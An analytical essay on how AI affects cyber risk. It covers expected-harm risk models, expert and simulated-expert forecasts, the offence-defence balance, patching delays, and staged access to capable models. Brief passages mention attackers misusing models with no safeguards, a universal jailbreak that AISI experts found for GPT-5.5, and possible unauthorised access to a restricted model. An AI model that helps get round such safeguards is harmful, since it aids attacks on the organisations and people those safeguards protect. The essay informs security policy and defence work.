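Forecasts of a published statistic are easier to check. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts predicted how much the FBI would record in losses from cyber-enabled crime. The FBI recorded $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table gives the median expert's predictions.

| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
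|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecast losses for 2031 are 52% higher than in the slow scenario, and the experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more.

Even with extremely capable AI, the median expert expected losses to grow more slowly than they recently had. Recorded losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, while the slow forecast implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2031 and the rapid one about 22%. Many respondents thought deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, would cause much of the rise, so the forecasts are only weak evidence about intrusions into networks.

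### Actors, attempts, success and damage

A forecast of total losses does not show why two forecasters disagree. A risk model breaks the total into parts:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 20 successful attacks and $10 million of harm a year.

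Two analysts agree that a new AI model will let each gang attempt 20 attacks a year instead of ten. One thinks the model will also raise the success rate to 3%, which gives 60 successful attacks and $30 million of harm. The other expects defenders to use the same model to fix flaws and catch intruders, holding the success rate to 1%. That gives 20 successful attacks and $10 million of harm, the same as before.

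As with the hospital's server, the two analysts agree about what the model can do but differ in their estimates of harm. Here the estimates differ threefold. To find out which of them was right, they would need to know how many attacks succeeded, because both expect the number of attempts to double.

### Nine kinds of attack in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of attack. The non-profit SaferAI led the work. The attackers range from amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices to spies working for the most capable states. Two of the attacks involve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and two involve sabotage of power companies.

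The researchers chose the nine attacks because they expected AI to make a noticeable difference in them, so the result that AI raises the risk in most of the nine does not show that it does so for most cyber attacks.

The model takes the steps within each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data. It includes a goal only if failing at it would stop the attack. It then multiplies the chances of achieving each goal, assuming that the attacker has achieved the earlier ones.

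For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, without AI, nine steps have chances of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, they give the whole attack a 6.4% chance. The researchers assumed ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this against outside figures. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This suggests that the overall scale is reasonable, but it cannot confirm the separate factors, because an overestimate of the number of attempts and an underestimate of the success rate could cancel out.

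Small changes to many steps can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the nine chances by a tenth, so that 50% became 55% and 90% became 99%, the chance of complete success would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

### Asking real and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effect on each factor using results from two public tests. Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions such as how likely a gang would be to complete a given step if its AI model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

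Neither test suits every factor. A model's success at set exercises is weak evidence of how well it would deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom, so the experts had to extrapolate. They also had to assume that attackers could use the model without any safeguards.

The researchers invited 43 security experts to join a Delphi panel, in which people make estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. Nine took part. For each factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After an online discussion, each expert gave final estimates alone. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each person, so the panel covered only ransomware against smaller firms.

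For the other eight scenarios, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists and had it answer as each one. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the panel's scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did. This may not indicate accuracy, because five descriptions given to one model may not produce five independent opinions.

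### What the model produced

The researchers turned each range of estimates into a probability distribution. A computer then drew a value for every factor, multiplied them and repeated this 100,000 times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
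|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the models of late 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The most likely loss is almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI, but AI can still change the average loss, which the researchers used to measure its effect. A small chance of enormous losses pulls that average far above the most likely value.

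By that measure, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most for the amateurs using false invoices. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, because the simulated experts thought this AI would hinder these skilled groups. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

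Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Some of the inputs are also out of date. The highest Cybench score they used was 55%, but Mythos Preview has since scored close to the maximum. The factors in the risk model that depend on Cybench are therefore already at their highest setting and cannot reflect further progress.

### Missing data, shared errors and rare catastrophes

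Attackers don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet, so nobody knows how many attacks people attempt or how often each step succeeds. Even the better-documented figures are unstable. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold one year and halved the next. Swings that large could hide a doubling caused by AI.

Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a word like "significant" does not. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay level, its makers know they have to review it. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because the cyber model assumes that all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI, so level losses could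 mean only that few of them did.

Errors that share a cause are more serious than independent ones. Suppose each of the four factors in the formula is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If they are all in the same direction, perhaps because the tests exaggerate how useful a model is to criminals, the total will be wrong by a factor of 16.

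The simulation partly allows for this. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's views affect every factor at once. But this cannot correct a mistake that all the experts make, or one built into the model. For instance, the model holds defences constant, which probably makes its estimates too high. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and say they could add defenders' responses later. Attackers would respond too, since more gangs would take up an attack that became more profitable.

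Rare catastrophes are hard to fit into a yearly average. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds $1 billion a year to expected harm, about ten times the loss in the ransomware example. Yet there is an 85% chance of going 16 years without such an attack, so a quiet period of that length is weak evidence that the risk is low. Murray and colleagues accept that such events are hard to estimate by intuition, and suggest modelling them separately.

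*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how often a worm (a self-spreading program) that destroys or locks data causes at least $1 billion of damage. Two such worms have done so since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. That is a rate of about 13% a year, based on only two events.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and proven forecasters in each round. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the kind of exploit a major computer worm needs, given three months of full-time work. The scenario assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of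 dollars.

They also calculated the risk from separate estimates of attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage, which gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the first major worm alone, with ranges spanning a factor of 10 to 100. Both methods give results in the billions of dollars, which is some reassurance that the result does not depend on the formula. The two results are not independent, though, because the respondents had all read an earlier version of the report.

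The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster thought 2029. The survey closed three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They had not studied Mythos in depth, but could not rule out that a downloadable model with the same ability and no safeguards would meet their definition.

Some catastrophes have never happened, so forecasters cannot calculate a rate from past events. Van der Merwe (2026), in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, considers an attack that would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, making it about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyber attack on a grid. Estimates of how likely such an attack is depend almost entirely on judgement about whether it is possible.

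### How developers turn risk models into thresholds

AI developers use risk models mainly to decide when a new AI model needs extra precautions. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, a company starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. It traces the steps an attacker would take and identifies the ones that are hardest without AI. It then tests whether its AI model would make those steps much easier, and sets a threshold at which it will add safeguards or restrict the model's development or release.

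| Basis of the threshold | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Easy to measure | More computing power does not always mean more risk |
| Capability in tests | Closer to risk than computing power, and easier to measure than risk | Tests may not measure the abilities that matter most |
| Outcome, such as a specified attack becoming possible | Linked directly to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
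| Risk, as a likelihood or severity of harm | Measures what people care about | Estimates are hard to make reliably |

Capability thresholds are the most common kind, and most companies set them for helping novices and for carrying out complete attacks without human involvement. OpenAI's "High" level, one below the "Critical" level that its Astra models reached, includes automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to the expected-harm formula because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but that phrase doesn't specify an amount. The Forum also says it is unclear what combination of test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

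Murray and colleagues want regulators or developers to set numerical limits on risk, as other industries do. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues argue that without a measure of risk, a company cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are sufficient.

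A numerical limit is difficult to apply when analysts disagree about expected harm, as the two in the invented example do. Suppose a developer promises extra precautions for any model that adds more than $15 million a year to expected harm. One analyst estimates that the new model adds $20 million, so the precautions would apply, while the other estimates that it adds nothing. A capability threshold avoids this dispute because both analysts agree on what the model can do, but it leaves out how well defenders will respond.

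## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker, so a more capable model does not automatically favour either side. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the phrase can also refer to the extent of the damage or how inconvenient an attack is. Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, and instead asks whether and how AI will shift it.

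### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It concludes that growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later, both in ground invasions and in the search for zero-days. A small army has to leave gaps along its border, and an invader can concentrate troops on one of them, but the gaps close if both armies grow large enough.

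Software flaws take the place of points along the border. When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so attackers know of flaws that defenders are not about to fix. That advantage shrinks as both sides come to find nearly all the flaws. A better AI tool has the same effect as more investment, because it finds more flaws for the same effort.

In a simple version of the argument, a program has n flaws, and each side has the same chance p of finding each one. A flaw is open to attack if the attackers find it and the defenders do not:

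flaws open to attack = n × p × (1 − p)

This assumes that every fix reaches every machine at once. If organisations install only a share f of the fixes, the number open on an average machine is

n × p × (1 − f × p)

For a program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Share of fixes installed | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Half | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| None | 10 | 50 | 90 |

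If organisations install every fix, better tools increase the number of open flaws until each side finds half of all flaws, and then reduce it. If organisations install only half of the fixes, the number keeps rising. It peaks at p = 1/(2f), where p is the share of flaws each side finds and f is the share of fixes installed, so it can fall again only if organisations install more than half of the fixes. Even if they install 90%, the number rises from 9.1 to 27.5, then falls to 17.1, and never returns to its starting level. Whether defenders gain more than attackers therefore depends heavily on how fast organisations install fixes.

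Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern for missile attacks on ships, where more missiles on both sides keep favouring the attacker. This is because interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship probably cannot launch enough of them to block every path.

### What the simple model leaves out

Garfinkel and Dafoe made three simplifying assumptions about the search for flaws: each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, no new flaws appear during the search, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as letting the two sides' discoveries overlap, do not remove the basic pattern.

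Defenders benefit when the flaws they find overlap with those attackers find. There seems to have been little overlap before AI. RUSI cites RAND research showing that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was privately discovered. If both sides now use similar models, they may find more of the same flaws. With complete overlap and every fix installed, attackers would have no flaws left to use. But if organisations installed only half of the fixes, 45 of the 100 flaws would still be open to attackers at p = 0.9, only slightly fewer than the 49.5 without overlap.

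The model also favours defenders too much, because it assumes that attackers must find each flaw themselves. They can also learn about a flaw from its published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. If attackers could use every flaw whose fix an organisation had not installed, the middle row of the table would become 14, 50 and 54. Attackers do respond to publication. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an older study of 18 flaws that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

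An attacker may also need only one flaw. Even if each side had an independent 99% chance of finding each of the 100 flaws, and every machine had the resulting fixes, there would be a 63% chance that at least one flaw was still open. By that standard defenders would have to be almost perfect, though an open flaw does not guarantee a successful intrusion.

### What defenders can do with AI

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI can fix flaws as well as find them. In the final, seven systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The seven systems also found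 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for such flaws. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the contest was easier than it appears from those figures. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. Language models helped most when a flaw was in a recent change to the code, or when the program accepted only inputs in a complicated format. Several systems broke down during the final, and a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. At least three-quarters of most teams' patches were valid, but for two teams the share was only 32% and 23%. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning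 team, so they had little reason to play down the contest.

Current models are much stronger than those of August 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date. The contest also ended once a system had submitted its patch, without requiring a volunteer to review it or a hospital to install it. The results are therefore evidence about p and about writing fixes, but not about f.

A software maker with enough staff can quickly fix the flaws that AI finds. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) found that the makers of the Chrome browser took a median of 50 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They took 16 to 26 days when an AI system was credited with finding the flaw. AI may tend to find flaws that are easier to fix, so the difference does not prove that AI reports lead to faster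 fixes.

Defenders also control their own networks, an advantage the model does not include. They can decide which machines outsiders can reach, keep important systems separate and watch for unusual activity. A flaw in a machine that no intruder can reach does little harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes leading technology companies that do not automatically trust even their own staff and machines on their networks.

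Many organisations make less use of this advantage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, the affected organisation was the first to spot the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. But the median time before an intrusion was noticed rose from 11 days to 14. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of about 15 hours to take over AISI's Zero Energy network, so a defender who took two weeks to notice an attack at that speed would be far too late to stop it.

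### Why fixes arrive late

Organisations often fail to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on an annual study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, and in 2025 the organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing, so the typical delay is longer.

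AI probably did not cause this decline. The data end in October 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that they predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

A growing workload is a more likely cause. The median organisation had 11 listed flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, organisations may have fixed roughly the same number each year while the number to fix grew. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but a limit on how many flaws organisations can fix would change the model a great deal. If they can install only 20 fixes, however many flaws the defenders find, the number of open flaws goes from 9 to 40 to 72 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9.

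Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so organisations that can fix only a limited number could gain more by choosing them well. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to a fix, which includes working out which known weaknesses matter most. But a good list of priorities does not seem to be enough, because CISA already publishes one and, according to Verizon's figures, organisations left most of the flaws on it unfixed or only partly fixed.

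Software makers have not become much faster at releasing fixes either. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on reports of flaws to makers, gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Many makers may be working to the deadline rather than as fast as they can. If so, finding flaws sooner would not by itself make them release fixes faster.

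Some equipment will never receive a fix, because the maker has gone out of business or no longer supports it. Every flaw that attackers find in it stays open, as in the last row of the table. The owner can replace the equipment or cut it off from the rest of the network. Routers and similar devices can be a problem even when their makers still support them, because many cannot run ordinary security software. Kutscher reports that intruders using one tool designed for such devices stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

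### Organisations without security staff

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual theory fits these organisations badly, because it assumes that defenders respond when attackers invest more. Many small firms have spent little on security because they did not expect an attack. Murphy and Stone think this was often reasonable, because there were far more vulnerable firms than skilled criminals.

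AI could make small organisations profitable to attack even if the organisations don't change. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 5% chance of earning a gang £40,000, so it is worth £2,000 on average. If the attack costs £5,000 in skilled work, the gang has no reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to £200, the gang can profitably attack that clinic and many others like it. Murphy and Stone expect most such organisations to improve their security only after they have suffered serious damage.

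Their argument is weaker for small firms that rely on large technology companies for most of their computing, because those companies install many of the fixes for them. Criminals' income may fall as well as their costs. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims said they did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to just under $140,000. In the clinic example, though, the gang's income would have to fall by 90% to cancel out the lower cost.

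### How soon attackers use new flaws

Published figures on how fast attackers move are hard to reconcile. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures, and *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives those of the Zero Day Clock, a continuously updated dataset. Garrity published VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
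|---|---|---|
| Google: mean time from patch to first attack | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock: median time from disclosure to first exploit | 771 days in 2018 | 0 days in 2025–2026 |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |

*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability*, by contrast, found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened, based on CISA's list.

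A negative number means attacks began before a patch was available. Google's mean can be negative even if many attacks begin after the patch, because a few zero-days that attackers used for months pull it down. Suppose attackers first used five flaws 60 days before the patch, 10 days before it, on the same day, 5 days after it and 30 days after it. The mean is −7 days and the median is 0, so Google's latest figure and the Zero Day Clock's could describe the same set of attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code in which the gap was much larger, with the code appearing after a median of 2 days but a mean of 91.

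Part of the fall from 771 days to zero is also due to how recent the latest flaws are. *Certifying Ghosts* appeared in July 2026, when flaws published in 2025 or 2026 had been public for less than 600 days, so attackers could not yet have taken 771 days to start using them. Some attackers will still start using flaws from those years, which will raise the median. All three series cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and investigators rarely publish the date of the first attack.

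The safest conclusion is that many attacks begin on or before the day a flaw becomes public, when there may be no patch to install. The figures do not show that AI caused this. *Certifying Ghosts* makes no such claim for its data, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Faster patching would still help, because known flaws and slow repairs remain central to the intrusions that companies suffer, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

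### The transition and the long run

The two sides may not improve at the same time. Suppose there are n flaws, and attackers find each one with probability a and defenders with probability d. If organisations install every fix, the expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have not fixed is n × a × (1 − d). With 100 flaws, this number is 45 if attackers reach 90% while defenders are still at 50%, but only 5 if defenders reach 90% while attackers are still at 50%. Once both sides reach 90%, it is 9 in either case. It is therefore consistent to believe that AI will eventually favour defenders and that the next two years will be bad.

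RUSI's commentary predicts that the danger will be greatest before defenders adapt. It compares AI to the automated hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s. Those tools also caused alarm, but serious defenders began using them to test their own systems, and both sides came to use them as standard equipment. The comparison is reassuring only if defenders can catch up before the next advance. A typical fix takes 96 to 119 days to release, going by the Zero Day Initiative's figures, and another 43 days to install, going by Verizon's. That is roughly five months in total, and AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles in about the same time. At that pace, each new generation of models could start another dangerous period before organisations had adapted to the previous generation.

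A long-run advantage for defenders is not guaranteed either. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools could decisively favour defence if defenders found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws a month and defenders remove 10% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 100, where additions and removals are equal. If AI lets defenders remove 50% a month, the number settles at 20. But if AI also leads programmers to write five times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the number returns to 100. Murphy and Stone quote Lohn's expectation that AI will bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though Lohn also thinks it may help people design safer systems.

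Much of the disagreement arises because the groups are considering different periods. Safety researchers who warn about a new model usually focus on the transition, when attackers may have its abilities before organisations have installed fixes. Advocates of rapid deployment often point to the long run, when they expect defenders to have removed most flaws, although OpenAI, in its open letter, also treated the coming months as a limited window for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity says that, for now, advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

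Security practitioners who stress slow patching doubt that every organisation will reach the long run in which defenders have the advantage. A clinic whose scanner no longer receives updates will remain vulnerable unless it replaces or isolates the scanner, however good the tools for finding flaws become.

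## The arguments for restricting and for releasing capable models

Organisations take months to fix their software, so it matters who can use a powerful new model in the meantime. The model's developer mostly decides who gets access.

### What most parties accept

In August 2026, companies with very different release policies signed the same open letter on cyber defence. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, among more than 100 signatories. In the letter, which OpenAI published, they agreed that worldwide advances in cyber skills could be "a net positive" because no single company should control the future. They also agreed that AI makes core security work faster and cheaper, and that old bugs, weak login checks, badly configured systems and underfunded security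 teams had left many organisations exposed.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and one of Anthropic's harshest critics, also accepts the danger. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* quotes him as saying the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", though he added that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics. On a podcast in April, he asked whether the company's warnings were real or a tactic, and said he would give it credit on cyber attacks. Hot Air quotes the podcast, along with Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, who said Mythos was "just a really good hacker" even when it used known weaknesses that organisations had not patched.

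The letter's signatories asked AI companies for "responsible model access" and asked governments to help expand access programmes for trusted defenders. They did not address the hardest question, which is how long everyone else should wait. A company that withholds its best model from the public and a company that sells its best model to anybody could therefore both sign such a letter.

### Who got access, and when

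In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few trusted users first and then widens access in steps. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, in different ways.

| Date in 2026 | Model or programme | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| April | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, expanded | Thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams |
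| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing, expanded | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); vetted defenders (Mythos 5) |
| 6 October | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, in three tiers | Vetted individuals and organisations |
| 30 November | Anthropic's new frontier models | No general release for now |

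For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

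OpenAI instead let defenders apply for access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the programme grew to thousands of people. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access it had in May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that refused fewer requests for work such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

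GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's short tasks. That spring, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted only the more permissive versions, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview altogether.

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in June, when it released Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with the standard safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request on a risky subject such as cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answered it. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for such a release. Three days after the release, a US government directive led the company to withdraw both models temporarily.

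Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the rules in force since October. People who haven't applied can still use the public models to review code, find flaws in their own source code and patch known problems, but filters may block work such as testing exploits. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of the three tiers of extra access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new organisation for the highest tier. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses its extra access to work for a client, which matters to clinics and small firms without their own security staff.

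At the end of November, Anthropic announced two separate measures. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model, which does not affect the models customers already use (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Defenders therefore keep access to the current models, as does anyone who has found a way round the safeguards on them.

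### The case for restriction

The argument for holding a model back has four premises, all of which Anthropic put forward in some form during the spring:

1. The model makes finding and exploiting flaws much cheaper and easier.
2. No available safeguard reliably stops the public from misusing it.
3. Important software becomes safer if its makers get the model before attackers do.
4. Attackers will not get an equally capable model for at least several months.

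According to this argument, the developer should first give the model to the most important defenders and release it to the public only once safeguards are stronger. There is a serious objection to each premise.

Sceptics doubt that the best models add much to what attackers can already do. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) that smaller models may achieve comparable results, but only with more technical skill, careful instructions and better supporting tools. This partly supports restriction, because if only the smaller models require expertise, withholding the better ones keeps non-experts from achieving those results.

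On safeguards, critics can answer that they don't have to be perfect. Releasing a model with safeguards reduces total losses if

B > q × A

where B is the losses that newly equipped defenders would prevent, A is the losses that attackers would cause if nothing stopped them from misusing the model, and q is the share of those losses that the safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose B is £20 million a month and A is £400 million. Release is then worthwhile if the safeguards prevent more than 95% of the losses. Somebody who puts A at £100 million would need them to prevent only 80%. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

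However, safeguards that stop 99% of misuse one week may stop very little the next if attackers find and share a universal jailbreak, like the one AISI's experts found for GPT-5.5. The safeguards may then remain ineffective until the developer repairs them, which is a good reason to want a wide safety margin before release.

Restricted access can fail too. Tangermann reports in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* that within weeks of launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. Nolan recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency, and that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks later used some of the leaked code. If each of 200 organisations has an independent 1% chance a year of letting an intruder use its account, there is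 an 87% chance that at least one will do so in a given year. The developer can close a stolen account, which limits the damage in a way that was impossible once the hacking tools had leaked. Theft of the model's parameters would be much worse, because the thieves could then run the model without going through the developer.

Whether a head start helps depends on how many flaws defenders fix. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies that fix their own code may have done better. In May, Anthropic wrote that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic chose these examples itself, and neither figure shows how many customers installed the fixes.

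A head start for a few organisations also helps others less if those organisations can't share what they find. According to Quartz (2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Sharing a warning before a patch exists could tip off attackers, so these organisations would still need to choose carefully whom they warn.

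Whether the last premise holds depends on other developers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By September, it had concluded that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was similar to Mythos Preview. Restriction could therefore help for less time than Anthropic had expected. This weakens the case for a long restriction, but makes it more important that defenders use a short one well.

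### The case for wide release

Advocates of wide release can also put their case in four premises:

1. Most organisations that need defending are outside any access programme.
2. People learn more about a model's strengths and dangers when many of them use it.
3. Restriction gives a few companies and officials too much power.
4. Rivals will release comparable models anyway.

They conclude that developers should release capable models soon, in most versions of the argument with safeguards against the most dangerous uses.

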